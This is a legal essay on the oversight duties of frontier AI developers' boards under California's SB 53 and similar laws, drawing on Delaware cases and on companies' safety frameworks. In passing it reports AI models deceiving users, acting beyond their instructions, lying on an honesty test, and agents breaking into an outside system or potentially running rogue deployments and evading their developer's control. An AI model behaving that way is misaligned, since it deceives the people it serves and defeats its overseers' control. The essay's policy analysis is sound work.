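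OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* leaves the company a great deal of discretion over how much risk to accept. OpenAI promises not to deploy a model if the risk that remains after its safeguards exceeds "acceptable" levels, but it decides what is acceptable, using what it calls a holistic judgment. Its procedural promises are much firmer. It will run a set of evaluations before deployment, document why it considers the remaining risks acceptable, and present material changes to the framework to a board committee. A court could easily tell whether OpenAI had written the justification, but would have much more trouble deciding whether it was good enough.

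The separation soon mattered. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Calvin and the Midas Project's founder told Fortune (2026) that an internal OpenAI model seemed to have reached "Critical" cybersecurity capability, the highest level in the Preparedness Framework. At that level, the Preparedness Framework requires safeguards during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release the model. The legal framework describes its top level of cybersecurity capability in very similar words but does not repeat that specific requirement. So even if the critics were right about the model, SB 53 may no longer have enforced the promise they were pointing to. OpenAI said in August that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

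The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that the Hugging Face break-in fell outside SB 53's disclosure and enforcement rules. This seriously limits the argument, because losing control of a model is not in itself a violation. Shareholders would still have to find a promise that the company broke.

### The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. The company had expected the model to be much better at handling tasks without human help, according to Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar." Jain said it showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what users had asked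 without checking back, according to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*.

The legal framework that OpenAI published in May does not include that bar. It sets no minimum score for alignment, meaning how reliably a model does what its developer intends. Its levels of loss-of-control risk mostly concern what a model can do, such as evade monitoring, rather than how often it actually deceives people. OpenAI calls most of these levels "exploratory" and says they may change substantially.

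OpenAI had mentioned stricter standards elsewhere. Four weeks before it shelved the model, it wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026) that models with critical cybersecurity capability need "a very high standard for alignment," but it did not say what would meet that standard. Its safety overview for the earlier GPT-6 Astra refers to an alignment evaluation that can block a model from internal use. GPT-6.1 Astra probably missed an internal standard of this kind.

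If OpenAI had released the model anyway, California could have argued that the remaining risk was unacceptable. OpenAI's own tests, which had found the model deceptive, would have been good evidence. But OpenAI could have replied that monitoring and other safeguards made the risk acceptable, and its framework leaves that judgment largely to the company. For the directors, overruling the safety team would have looked much more like a business decision than a decision to break the law.

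OpenAI had announced a very high standard for alignment, so releasing the model while implying that the model met it would have risked violating the ban on misleading statements. But the ban would not have prevented the release if OpenAI had openly admitted that the model fell short.

A developer could close this gap by writing its alignment standard into its legal framework. Releasing a model that failed the standard would then violate the statute, and the directors would have to treat the test results as a compliance matter. But that would expose the company to more penalties and its directors to more lawsuits.

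## The case that only documents and reports become compliance matters

The opposing view of the state laws starts from the fact that no law makes a developer take on that exposure. On this narrow view, directors must oversee whether the company writes its framework, follows it, describes it honestly and reports incidents on time. How much catastrophic risk the company accepts remains a business decision, because no legislature has set a limit.

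A careful defender of the narrow view accepts that breaking a promise in the framework is unlawful, but holds that the duty is to keep the company's conduct consistent with its current document. On this view, if the filter for dangerous biology requests won't be ready by launch, the directors can either delay the launch or amend the framework to remove that promise.

I think the board needs reports on safeguards as well as paperwork, because directors can't choose between these options unless someone tells them the filter is missing, and launching without doing either would break the law. But this only settles what directors must know. Once they know, the narrow view still leaves the decision to them.

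### What the legislature left out

In the findings of SB 53, as AGORA reproduces them, the legislature states that safety will depend "in part" on due care proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks. This is close to the ordinary test for negligence. The legislature therefore had the language for a duty of care, but put it in the findings, which are not binding, and left it out of the list of duties.

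The bill's history supports the same conclusion. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for legislators, calls the bill's approach "very light-touch." According to the analysis, developers only have to say "whether and how" they assess, mitigate and manage catastrophic risks. If "whether" is read literally, a developer could comply by stating that it doesn't do one of these things.

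California's legislature had also passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* notes that SB 53 lacks that bill's prohibitions on deployment, mandatory audits and dedicated regulatory board. It describes the result as transparency and incident reporting "without substantive safety mandates." In New York, the version of the RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the 2026 amendment dropped the ban. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think tank's comparison of state bills, finds that across the country the most demanding bills failed and the ones that mirrored industry practice became law.

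This history is strong evidence that SB 53 creates no general duty to be careful, but much weaker evidence that companies are free to break their own promises. A legislature can decline to set a safety standard and still hold each company to the standard it sets for itself, and the committee's summary of the bill includes the duty to comply.

California negligence law already requires due care, and SB 53 leaves that law in place, but this probably doesn't help shareholders much. Almost every company risks losing a negligence suit when it sells a product, and that looks more like a business risk than a compliance matter.

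### Anthropic's decision to drop its pause commitment

Anthropic tested these limits in February 2026, when it withdrew the best-known safety promise in the industry.

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy defined levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each would require. Anthropic described it as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable, which implied that the company would pause if the safeguards weren't ready. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on February 24, contains no such commitment.

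Anthropic's main reason was competition. It argues in the policy that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections "would set the pace," and the careful ones would lose their chance to do safety research. The company now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone. Those recommendations include security strong enough to resist some of the best-resourced thieves.

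Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, gave another reason. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* quotes him as saying that the old policy had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities." Karnofsky did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgments under that pressure. But his remark shows that a binding promise to stop when a test finds danger gives a company a reason to hope the test finds nothing.

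Williams and Freund analyze the new policy in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, published on the website of the research group GovAI. They point out that although Anthropic dropped its pause commitment, it kept its existing safeguards and promised regular reports on the overall risk from its models, including some that it uses only internally. They also note that the old policy already let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same capabilities without equivalent protections. They came to view the update fairly favorably, but thought that dropping the pause commitment made Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks.

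Anthropic made the change openly, publishing the full text and an announcement (2026) on the day the policy took effect. Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a longer defense published the same day, concedes that people could easily have got the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast," and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. One commenter on the post replied that Anthropic employees had described the policy in just those terms more than a dozen times. The company's version history links to marked-up comparisons for versions 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3, but not for 3.0, the version that changed the most. By July 8 the policy had reached version 3.4.

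Anthropic almost certainly did not break the law, and no regulator appears to have suggested that it did. The company's legal framework for SB 53 was its Frontier Compliance Framework, not the Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic had published that framework two months earlier and announced that the older policy would remain voluntary. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) dates this to December 19, less than two weeks before the law took effect. OpenAI similarly separated its legal framework from its voluntary policy the following May.

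Even if the older policy had been the legal framework, Anthropic would probably have complied with SB 53, because it published the change and its reasons immediately, and the law allows 30 days.

Only the ban on misleading statements might have caused trouble, since it also covers voluntary policies. For almost eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic's public policy still implied a pause that the company may already have been planning to abandon. An aggressive prosecutor could call that misleading. But the policy had always allowed for revision, and later withdrawing a sincere promise does not make it a false statement.

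Gallagher, a critic of Anthropic who writes for the Midas Project, concludes that the company now has a detailed policy that isn't legally binding and a binding one that is "vague and discretionary." On Gallagher's reading, the compliance framework defines tiers of risk but attaches no binding mitigations to them, so an auditor would probably find that Anthropic had followed it. Anthropic says that the framework explains its approach to mitigations for weapons, cyberattacks, sabotage and loss of control. But if Gallagher is roughly right, shareholders who thought the February decision reckless would have no grounds to sue, because they would be asking a court to second-guess a choice that the legislature had left to the company and that the company made for reasons it explained at length.

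Defenders of the broad view can answer with Anthropic's own account of the law. When it endorsed the bill, Anthropic said that developers would have to be publicly accountable for the commitments in their frameworks or face penalties. It later wrote that SB 53 ensures that companies can't abandon their commitments "quietly." A company can still abandon them publicly, but until it does, every commitment in the framework the law requires is binding.

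Some developers have made promises that a court could easily enforce. In August 2025 xAI published a framework that barred the deployment of any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later, Gallagher reports, xAI released a coding model that scored 71.9 percent. xAI said the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. SB 53 was not yet in force, but if a large developer did the same today under the framework that law requires, California would have a good case, and directors who knew about the score would have a serious legal problem. A well-advised company might therefore move the numerical limit to a voluntary policy.

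### The SolarWinds decision

The leading Delaware decision for the narrow view is *Construction Industry Laborers Pension Fund v. Bingle* (2022), usually called SolarWinds. SolarWinds sold network management software to businesses and government agencies. In 2020 hackers, believed to be Russian, slipped malicious code into one of its products, Orion. According to the law firm Proskauer, they used it to infect SolarWinds' customers. As many as 18,000 customers received the infected software. The company's share price fell sharply, and pension funds that held its shares sued the directors for failing to oversee cybersecurity.

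The complaint described a careless company, where the password to a server had at one point been "solarwinds123." The board had assigned cybersecurity to two committees. One received a briefing on it in February 2019, but according to the complaint, neither committee reported to the full board about it in the nearly two years before the attack came to light. Cybersecurity was central to the company's business because its software ran inside other organizations' networks.

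Vice Chancellor Sam Glasscock III dismissed the case anyway. The formal reason, as Sullivan & Cromwell (2022) explain, was that the shareholders had not shown that asking the board to sue would have been futile. Glasscock thought the directors were unlikely to be liable, for both legal and factual reasons.

The shareholders could not identify any statute or regulation that SolarWinds had broken by having poor security. They relied on 2018 guidance from the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal regulator of public companies. That guidance explained what companies should tell investors about cybersecurity risks and incidents, but did not require any particular security measures, so a company with terrible security could follow it by describing that security accurately. Glasscock therefore treated the case as one of business risk, in which outside criminals had harmed the company,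 rather than one in which directors had let the company break the law.

The facts were also too weak to show bad faith. The board had made some effort to have a reporting system, since the committees were real and one of them had received a briefing. Glasscock thought information flowed poorly from the committees to the board, but the board still had a system. The shareholders' red-flag claim was weak too, because the briefing was a warning about cyber threats in general and the shareholders did not allege that the directors had known about the password.

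The Delaware Supreme Court affirmed the decision in 2023, according to the citation in H2O's *Constr. Indus. Laborers Pension Fund v. Bingle* (2022). *Court of Chancery Finds That Complaint Fails To Adequately Plead Caremark Claim*, a summary by the law firm Morris James, reports the opinion's observation that oversight claims that survive a motion to dismiss have generally involved violations of positive law.

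### How far SolarWinds applies to AI developers

The same argument can be made about AI developers. SB 53 has "Transparency" in its official name, and most of its provisions are about what developers must publish or report. If disclosure guidance did not make bad cybersecurity a compliance matter, then a transparency statute arguably does not make dangerous AI one either.

One difference is that SB 53 is a statute with penalties, whereas the shareholders in SolarWinds relied on guidance. But this matters less than it seems, because a statute that required only disclosure would not make good security compulsory, and so would not help shareholders who complained about poor security.

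The more important difference is that SB 53 also regulates what the developer does. If a similar statute had covered SolarWinds, the company would have had to publish a security protocol and comply with it. If the protocol had promised strong passwords on every server, using the password "solarwinds123" would have violated positive law, and the shareholders would have had the link to lawbreaking that their case lacked. If it had promised only "appropriate" access controls, the shareholders would have had to argue about what "appropriate" meant.

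But the shareholders would probably have lost even with the strong promise. The directors did not know about the password, and they had committees responsible for watching for such problems. A statute can turn a security failure into a legal violation, but the violation doesn't prove that directors acted in bad faith. People who compare SB 53 with the SolarWinds guidance tend to focus on whether there was positive law and overlook that the shareholders also had to show bad faith.

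A commentary on JD Supra treats the case as a reason for boards to pay attention to any cybersecurity rules that bind their companies. The same advice applies to AI. A board should find out which of the company's safeguards appear in its legal framework, because a failure of one of those is a compliance matter from the start.

For everything else, SolarWinds remains a strong precedent against holding directors liable. Suppose a framework promises only the safeguards that the developer considers proportionate. The directors learn that a rival has much better protections against misuse, but decide in good faith that matching them would cost too much. If a terrorist then misuses the company's model, the directors' decision may look terrible, but shareholders will struggle to find a promise that the company broke. They would have to persuade the court that this was the extreme case in which directors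 can be liable without a violation of positive law.

### California's proposals for state standards

Some of the best evidence for the narrow view comes from the governor who signed SB 53. In September 2026 Newsom issued Executive Order N-9-26, which convened experts to recommend changes to the state's AI safety laws. The state's Government Operations Agency published the resulting report on November 18. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarizes its main proposals:

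- The state, "not companies themselves," should set baseline standards that all AI companies must follow.
- Companies should have to undergo independent safety testing and verification throughout training, development and deployment.
- Companies should have to develop verified protocols for containing risks and shutting down their models, and the state should be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.
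- The state should have the power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

The first proposal would make little sense if California already had such standards. Governor Newsom also accuses the federal government of leaving AI regulation to the companies and so "allowing the fox to guard the henhouse." SB 53 also lets the companies write the rules, though it requires more paperwork from them.

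Defenders of the broad view can fairly object that courts are usually wary of this kind of evidence. A governor's office in 2026 is not the legislature that passed SB 53 in 2025, and people often propose an explicit rule because an existing one is unclear. The inference is still fairly safe here, because SB 53 contains no baseline standard that could be unclear. Their better reply is that the proposals don't affect the argument about promises, because the state can enforce a company's own standard even if it has not set one itself.

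The order also directed state agencies to speed up work on two recently signed laws. SB 813 establishes a framework for independent verification organizations, which can assess AI systems for safety and risk. AB 1405 creates a state registry for AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. Together, the laws could provide the routine checks that Americans for Responsible Innovation found missing from SB 53.

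The proposals are not yet law, but they may be soon. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has pledged to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). If the legislature adopts the proposals, the narrow view will lose its main premise in California. A board could no longer avoid a required test for biological weapons risk by removing it from the company's framework. Directors who kept a model running after the state had ordered a shutdown could not defend that decision as a business judgment. A cap on recursive self-improvement would bring part of the company's research plan under the law, so directors would need to know how much of the work on the next model was being done by the current one.

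A statute could make state standards compulsory, or it could let developers volunteer for verification in return for some benefit, such as protection in lawsuits. If verification were voluntary, a developer that failed it or never applied would have broken no law. Its directors would be in much the same position as SolarWinds' directors, because any good advice they ignored would not have been binding.

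## How courts judged boards in industries with safety regulation

No Delaware court appears to have ruled on an oversight claim against the directors of a frontier AI developer. The closest precedents involve an ice cream maker, an aircraft manufacturer and a drug company, all regulated for safety. In each case the court refused to dismiss the shareholders' claim. Such a ruling gives shareholders a strong position in settlement talks, but it does not establish that the directors did anything wrong, because at that stage the judge must assume that the facts alleged in the complaint are true.

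### Listeria at Blue Bell

Blue Bell Creameries sold only ice cream. In 2015 listeria, a dangerous bacterium, spread from its plants into its products. Eight adults in Kansas and Texas fell ill, and three died. Blue Bell recalled everything it made, closed all its plants and laid off more than a third of its workers. It then ran so short of cash that it had to accept an investment that diluted its existing shareholders.

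Chief Justice Leo Strine's 2019 opinion in *Marchand v. Barnhill, et al* describes the rules Blue Bell worked under. The company had to write and implement a food safety plan that identified hazards, set controls to limit them and provided for monitoring those controls. This looks a lot like the duty to write and follow a frontier AI framework, but federal law also forbade Blue Bell to sell contaminated food, regardless of what was in its plan.

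Inspectors had been finding problems since 2009, when they saw condensation dripping into cartons waiting to be filled. Tests found listeria five times in 2013 and ten times in 2014, and executives knew about the results. According to the complaint, the directors heard nothing about listeria until February 2015, two days after the first recall began. The minutes of their 2014 meetings mention sanitation once, in an executive's report that an outside audit "went well."

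The Court of Chancery dismissed the case. It found that Blue Bell had a sanitation manual, outside testing and the monitoring systems that food regulators required, and that executives regularly told the board about operations. The court thought the shareholder was really complaining that the systems had worked badly.

The Delaware Supreme Court reversed. The board had no committee for food safety, set aside no regular time to discuss it and did not require executives to deliver safety reports. Strine stressed that directors have to "try" to set up a reporting system, though they have wide discretion over its design.

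### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX planes crashed, one in October 2018 and the other in March 2019, killing everyone on board. The plane's engines tended to tilt its nose up, so Boeing had added software to push the nose down. The software relied on a single sensor that often failed, and in both crashes the software drove the plane toward the ground.

In *In re Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (2021), Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn allowed both a reporting-system claim and a red-flag claim to proceed. Boeing's board had five committees, but none was responsible for airplane safety. An internal group that handled employees' safety complaints had no way to pass them to the directors. When the board approved the new plane in 2011, no director asked whether the larger engines would affect safety, according to three people who were present.

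The red-flag claim concerned the months between the crashes. After the first crash, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) estimated that, without a fix, the software would cause a fatal crash every two to three years. Boeing reached a similar conclusion in its own analysis, but the chief executive kept telling the board that the fleet was safe. The directors knew of a newspaper report that Boeing had withheld information about the software. They made their first call about the crash optional, and in February 2019, a few weeks before the second crash, they formally decided to put off any investigation.

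Bad faith is usually the hardest part of an oversight case to prove, but here the directors' emails showed it. After the second crash, one director wrote in an email that he and a colleague had served on another company's board, which began every meeting with product quality and safety. Zurn took such emails as evidence that the directors knew what they should have been doing. Boeing's board later agreed to settle for $237.5 million, JD Supra reports.

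### Compliance with the regulator's rules as a defense

Both boards argued that regulators already monitored safety. Blue Bell's directors pointed to extensive federal and state rules and regular inspections, according to Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors' Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019). The court replied that nominal compliance with regulations does not show that a company's board was monitoring safety. The executives' general reports on operations did not defeat the claim either, as Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Caremark Liability for Regulatory Compliance Oversight* notes.

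Boeing's directors had a slightly better version of this defense. They said they had overseen the plane's safety by following the FAA's long certification review. Zurn was unconvinced, because the board had followed the review to learn when Boeing could start selling planes. The certificate was also weak evidence of safety. Boeing employees had misled the FAA about the software, and a warning light required by the certified design did not work in at least 80 percent of the planes Boeing delivered.

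A frontier developer's board could easily make the same mistake. The company might publish its framework on time, file every incident report and pass its Illinois audit, while its directors never discuss whether anyone could use its models to build a weapon. Under *Marchand*, proof that the company obeyed every AI law would not show that the directors had made any effort to oversee its most serious risk.

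It is less clear what directors have to oversee. *Marchand* and *Boeing* may mean only that directors must monitor compliance with safety law themselves, rather than infer it from the absence of trouble with regulators. Or they may mean that directors must monitor safety whether or not the law sets a standard. Some of the language favors the broader reading. Strine faulted Blue Bell's board for having no system to monitor food safety "performance or compliance," and Zurn wrote that a board can fail in its duty even if the company's product satisfies its regulator on its face. But shareholders had alleged serious breaches of safety rules at both companies, so neither court had to decide what the directors would have owed if the companies had followed the law.

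### The trial rules that Clovis chose for itself

The Clovis case better supports the argument that a company's own promises can create compliance risk. Clovis Oncology had no drugs on the market and depended heavily on an experimental treatment for lung cancer. Before a clinical trial begins, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires the company to agree to a protocol, which sets how the trial will measure success. Clovis could have written its own measure but adopted a standard one called RECIST, partly because investors trusted it.

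According to the complaint, a patient counts as responding to the drug under RECIST only if a second scan confirms that the tumor has shrunk. Clovis also counted unconfirmed responses. It told investors that about 60 percent of patients had responded, when the confirmed figure turned out to be between 28 and 34 percent. Its shares fell 70 percent when it published the confirmed figure, losing more than $1 billion in value. Clovis later settled a lawsuit by investors for $142 million in cash and stock, and paid a $20 million penalty to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

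Vice Chancellor Joseph Slights, in *In re Clovis Oncology, Inc. Derivative Litigation* (2019), thought a claim that the board lacked a reporting system was unlikely to succeed, because a board committee was responsible for compliance with FDA rules and the directors discussed the company's drug trial at every meeting. But he let the claim that the board ignored red flags proceed, because the board's slides had labeled the trial's response rate "unconfirmed." Several directors were experts in drug development, and they did nothing while the company kept publishing the higher, unconfirmed rate.

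The Clovis case involved both business risk and compliance risk. The chance that the drug would not work was a business risk, and nobody could have sued the directors for taking it. Measuring the results in a way that broke the protocol was a compliance matter, even though Clovis had chosen the standard. By the same reasoning, if a developer promises in its framework to run a certain test, running it becomes a compliance matter, while the decision to build the model remains a business risk.

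Clovis's directors also argued that the FDA had accepted unconfirmed results for interim reports and that its guidance was unclear. Slights left that dispute for a later stage, when the parties could present evidence. This should worry AI developers that rely on ambiguous wording. If OpenAI's directors were sued over a sentence like the one in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, the ambiguity might help them at trial but would not necessarily end the case early. The shareholders would still need evidence like the slides to show that the directors knew the company was breaking its promise.

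There are two reasons not to rely too heavily on *Clovis*. The FDA had to agree to the protocol and could refuse to approve the drug if the company departed from it, so Clovis couldn't change the protocol on its own when the results disappointed. An AI developer can amend its framework without anyone's approval. Slights also warned that the shareholders might struggle to prove that the directors' failure had caused the loss, because the drug may never have worked. A shareholder suing over a missing AI safeguard would have the same problem if the attacker could probably have got around the safeguard anyway.

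### Regulated companies whose boards won

Shareholders often lose even when the company has clearly broken the law. ACC Docket's *Managing Caremark Risks*, an article for in-house lawyers, describes several such cases:

- Centene, a managed care company, paid more than $500 million to settle claims over an illegal scheme by some of its officers. The Court of Chancery dismissed the suit in 2024, partly because the shareholders had not shown that most directors knew the compliance system was inadequate.
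- Walgreens overbilled for insulin pens. The court thought billing errors on a single product were "well beneath the board's typical purview."
- FedEx shipped cigarettes illegally, but they were such a tiny part of its business that the court did not consider the risk mission-critical.

FedEx's defense would not help Anthropic or OpenAI, whose main business is frontier AI. It might appeal to Alphabet or Meta, which earn most of their money from advertising, but the Court of Chancery has accepted that a risk can be a central compliance matter even for a large, diversified company, as it did with Walmart's handling of opioid prescriptions. In the McDonald's litigation, the court considered the company's own statements about the importance of respectful workplaces. AI developers repeatedly say that catastrophic risk is among the most important problems they face, so their directors would have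 trouble arguing that it was too minor for the board.

The suit against the directors of AmerisourceBergen, a drug wholesaler that paid billions of dollars in opioid settlements, tests more directly whether grave harm is enough. The Court of Chancery dismissed it in 2022, after a federal court in West Virginia had found that the company complied with the rules on suspicious orders. The Delaware Supreme Court revived the suit in December 2023 because the Court of Chancery had given that finding too much weight. Neither Delaware court treated the deaths from opioids as a substitute for lawbreaking. ACC Docket explains that the main dispute in both courts was whether the company had broken the rules.

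This is a problem for an AI developer's shareholders. Even if terrorists used the company's model in an attack, a court would probably begin by asking which law the company had broken.

### New cybersecurity rules after SolarWinds

Cybersecurity was largely a business risk for SolarWinds, because no binding law required the company to have good security. Regulators have since adopted stricter rules, so cybersecurity is the closest example of what happens when an existing business risk becomes regulated.

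The SEC's 2023 rules require public companies to disclose a material cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. Companies must also describe each year how they manage cyber risk and how the board oversees it. ACC Docket raises the possibility that these rules will widen the oversight duty, but no Delaware decision appears to have settled whether they do.

The disclosure rules probably widen directors' duty to oversee legal compliance only a little. A board that lets the company hide a serious breach now has a compliance problem, and so does one that claims to oversee cyber risk when it doesn't. But like the guidance in the SolarWinds case, the rules require disclosure, not good security.

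New York's cybersecurity regulation, known as Part 500, goes much further. The state's Department of Financial Services, which also houses the new AI office, issued it for the banks, insurers and other companies it regulates. These companies must assess their risks, test their systems for weaknesses and use multi-factor authentication, such as a code in addition to a password. Amendments adopted in 2023 also require the board or an equivalent body to oversee cyber risk. A bank that leaves out a required control breaks the law even if it discloses the omission, so its directors would find the SolarWinds defense much harder to use.

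The state AI laws combine both approaches. The transparency reports resemble the disclosures the SEC requires, while the duty to comply with the framework is more like Part 500, except that the developer chooses the controls. A developer therefore has the same kind of obligation as a New York bank only for the controls that its framework specifically promises.

### Harm to outsiders as the real test

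Some scholars doubt that lawbreaking explains these cases. Claire Hill, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, and Zohreh Zakiani (2026) argue that the oversight duty should cover more than legal compliance. In *What Should Caremark Encompass?*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, Hill points out that the most successful claims, such as *Marchand* and *Boeing*, involved obvious and shocking harm to people outside the company. That harm also damaged the company's reputation and finances, arguably as much as any legal penalty did. On this view, a plausible purpose of the duty is to make directors watch for harm to others that could badly hurt the company, even if it is lawful.

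A commentary on *Boeing* (2021) in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance similarly places the case in a series that followed a "corporate trauma" over product safety.

Hill adds that lawbreaking does not always lead to liability, citing a suit against Qualcomm's directors in which the company disputed the finding that it had acted illegally. She also wonders about companies such as Uber and Airbnb, whose strategy was to challenge the law, though no court has ruled on that example.

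If courts applied this view to AI, much of the argument about frameworks would be unnecessary. A model that helped someone release a pathogen could endanger thousands of strangers and destroy its developer. Directors would have to monitor that risk even if their company had promised nothing in its framework, and deleting a promise would not reduce their duty.

*Marchand* and *Boeing* can't show whether harm or lawbreaking matters more, because each case involved both. Cases with only one of the two mostly suggest that lawbreaking matters more. In *Clovis*, the company allegedly broke the rules of its clinical trial and most of the harm fell on investors, but the claim survived. Clovis also understated a serious side effect that could have endangered patients, so the case doesn't fully separate the two. SolarWinds' customers suffered a great deal from a hack that involved no violation by the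 company, and the shareholders lost their suit. Hill could reply that a hacked network is far less shocking than a plane crash. No Delaware court seems to have decided a case in which a company lawfully caused mass deaths while its board paid no attention.

The Edmond & Lily Safra Center for Ethics takes a position close to Hill's, suggesting that a risk outside positive law could be mission-critical if the company depends heavily on the activity, the risk is widespread, and nonbinding standards call for action. Frontier AI would easily meet all three conditions. But the center drew these conditions from the SolarWinds case, where the judge agreed that cybersecurity was mission-critical but still dismissed the claim.

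### Whether a wider duty would discourage lawful risks

The main objection to Hill and Zakiani's proposal is that it would make directors too cautious. Courts leave business risk to directors to avoid the same problem. Suppose a board approves a model that its experts believe has a 1-in-100,000 chance of contributing to a disaster, and the disaster happens. Directors who feared a lawsuit over such a decision might refuse to release useful models.

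Hill gives three replies. First, the duty concerns only process, so directors who follow a good process are safe. Second, many other rules and norms already make companies look beyond legality. The American Law Institute, for example, defines compliance risk to include harm from violating a company's own code of ethics. Third, Delaware judges have long used their opinions to tell directors how to behave without making them pay damages, and a wider duty could work largely in that way.

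The first reply is convincing for reporting-system claims. A board can protect itself by making a committee responsible for catastrophic risk and requiring regular reports, and neither step prevents the company from releasing anything. The reply is less convincing for red-flag claims. If a safety team warns that a lawful release is dangerous and the directors go ahead, a court can hardly decide whether they ignored the warning without judging how good their reasons were, which courts try to avoid doing.

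If the third reply is right, the wider duty mostly guides directors' conduct. That may improve boards, but shareholders will rarely recover anything when directors fall short.

One of Hill's own examples also shows how hard it would be to limit the wider duty. After a woman died of an allergic reaction at a restaurant in a Disney shopping complex, Disney argued that her husband had to go to arbitration instead of court because he had once signed up for a trial of its streaming service. Disney soon dropped the argument. Hill thinks failing to consider carefully whether to waive arbitration would arguably fall within the wider duty. The episode was a public relations disaster, but if the board of a company as large as Disney had to oversee every such decision, it would have little time for anything else.

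A narrower duty seems more defensible. Directors would have to stay informed about any risk that could kill many people and ruin the company, but they could still decide which lawful risks to accept. That would fit the language of *Marchand*, and it would do little to discourage innovation because directors would keep that freedom.

### How the frontier AI laws differ from the older regimes

The older regimes also rely heavily on documents that companies write. The main difference is that they have binding safety standards behind those documents.

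| | Food | New drugs | Aircraft | State frontier AI laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the safety document | The company, with required contents | The company, with the FDA's agreement | The company, for FAA review | The company, on required topics |
| Must the company follow it? | Yes | Yes | Yes, it must build to the approved design | Yes |
| Safety standard set by law | No contaminated food | The drug must be safe and effective | The design must be airworthy | None |
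| Approval before sale | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Routine outside checks | Government inspections | Government inspections | Government inspections | Private audits in Illinois from 2028 |
| Can the regulator stop sales over safety? | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The legal safety standard probably matters most to directors. Contaminated ice cream is illegal even if the manufacturer followed its safety plan, so a food company's board can hardly separate safety from compliance. But a frontier developer that follows a weak framework can release a dangerous model without violating the state AI laws. This difference is the best reason to think *Marchand* applies only in part. Its requirement of a board-level reporting system applies easily to AI developers, but the AI laws let each developer decide how much safety that system must check for.

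Because an AI developer does not face routine inspections, its shareholders may have less evidence than Blue Bell's did, unless the company's internal records are unusually frank. Inspectors gave Blue Bell's executives years of written warnings, which shareholders later used to show how much never reached the board. Until the Illinois audits begin, an AI developer will get most of its warnings from its own tests and employees.

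In one respect, the AI laws involve directors more directly than the older rules did. Zurn, quoting *Marchand*, observed that routine regulatory requirements are not usually aimed at the board. Under SB 53, employees' safety reports must reach the directors every quarter. But a quarter with no reports may mean nothing is wrong, or nobody was willing to complain. Blue Bell's board failed partly because it heard about safety only when executives chose to mention it, and a board that waits for employees to speak up has a similar weakness.

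## Whether loss of control and internal use of models are covered

An AI model can do damage before its developer releases it, because employees give it access to code, computers and sometimes the internet while they test it or use it in their own work. This stage can last for months. OpenAI, for example, had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it (Pistillo, 2025, *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*).

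*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) describes what could go wrong in that time, especially if the company uses its models to build better ones. Misaligned agents or rogue employees could cause harm from inside the company. The models' dangerous abilities could improve too fast for governments to notice. Thieves could steal a model, or a model could copy itself to computers outside the company.

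Misaligned agents are already a realistic worry. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally in early 2026. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), those agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment," in which they would run on their own without people knowing. A board that discusses safety only just before product launches would miss this risk, because it arises during internal use.

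### What it means for a model to evade control

The three state laws cover loss of control. Their definition of catastrophic risk includes a frontier model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user." The definition also applies to a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model, so it covers risks from models that nobody outside the company uses.

None of the statutes defines "evading" or "control." A model that copies itself to an outside server clearly evades control, and one that ignores a single instruction during a long coding task arguably does too, though that is not a catastrophe. The statutes distinguish the two cases mainly by their thresholds for deaths, injuries and property damage.

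A developer must guard against a disaster that would meet the thresholds, even if none has happened yet. The Hugging Face break-in came nowhere near those thresholds, but an escape like that may show a foreseeable risk that a more capable model will escape and do far more harm.

Some misalignment still falls outside the definition. For example, a company's engineers might rely on a model more each month until none of them understands the systems they run. They would have lost control in an important sense, but no single incident would occur until something broke.

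Lost share value does not count as property damage either, even if a model sabotaged its developer's main product and the company's market value fell by $200 billion. A risk that could ruin the company but hurt nobody else is therefore a business risk under these laws, even though shareholders may care about it most. Damage to the company's own models might count as property damage, because the statutes don't exclude the developer's intangible property.

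### Duties that apply before release

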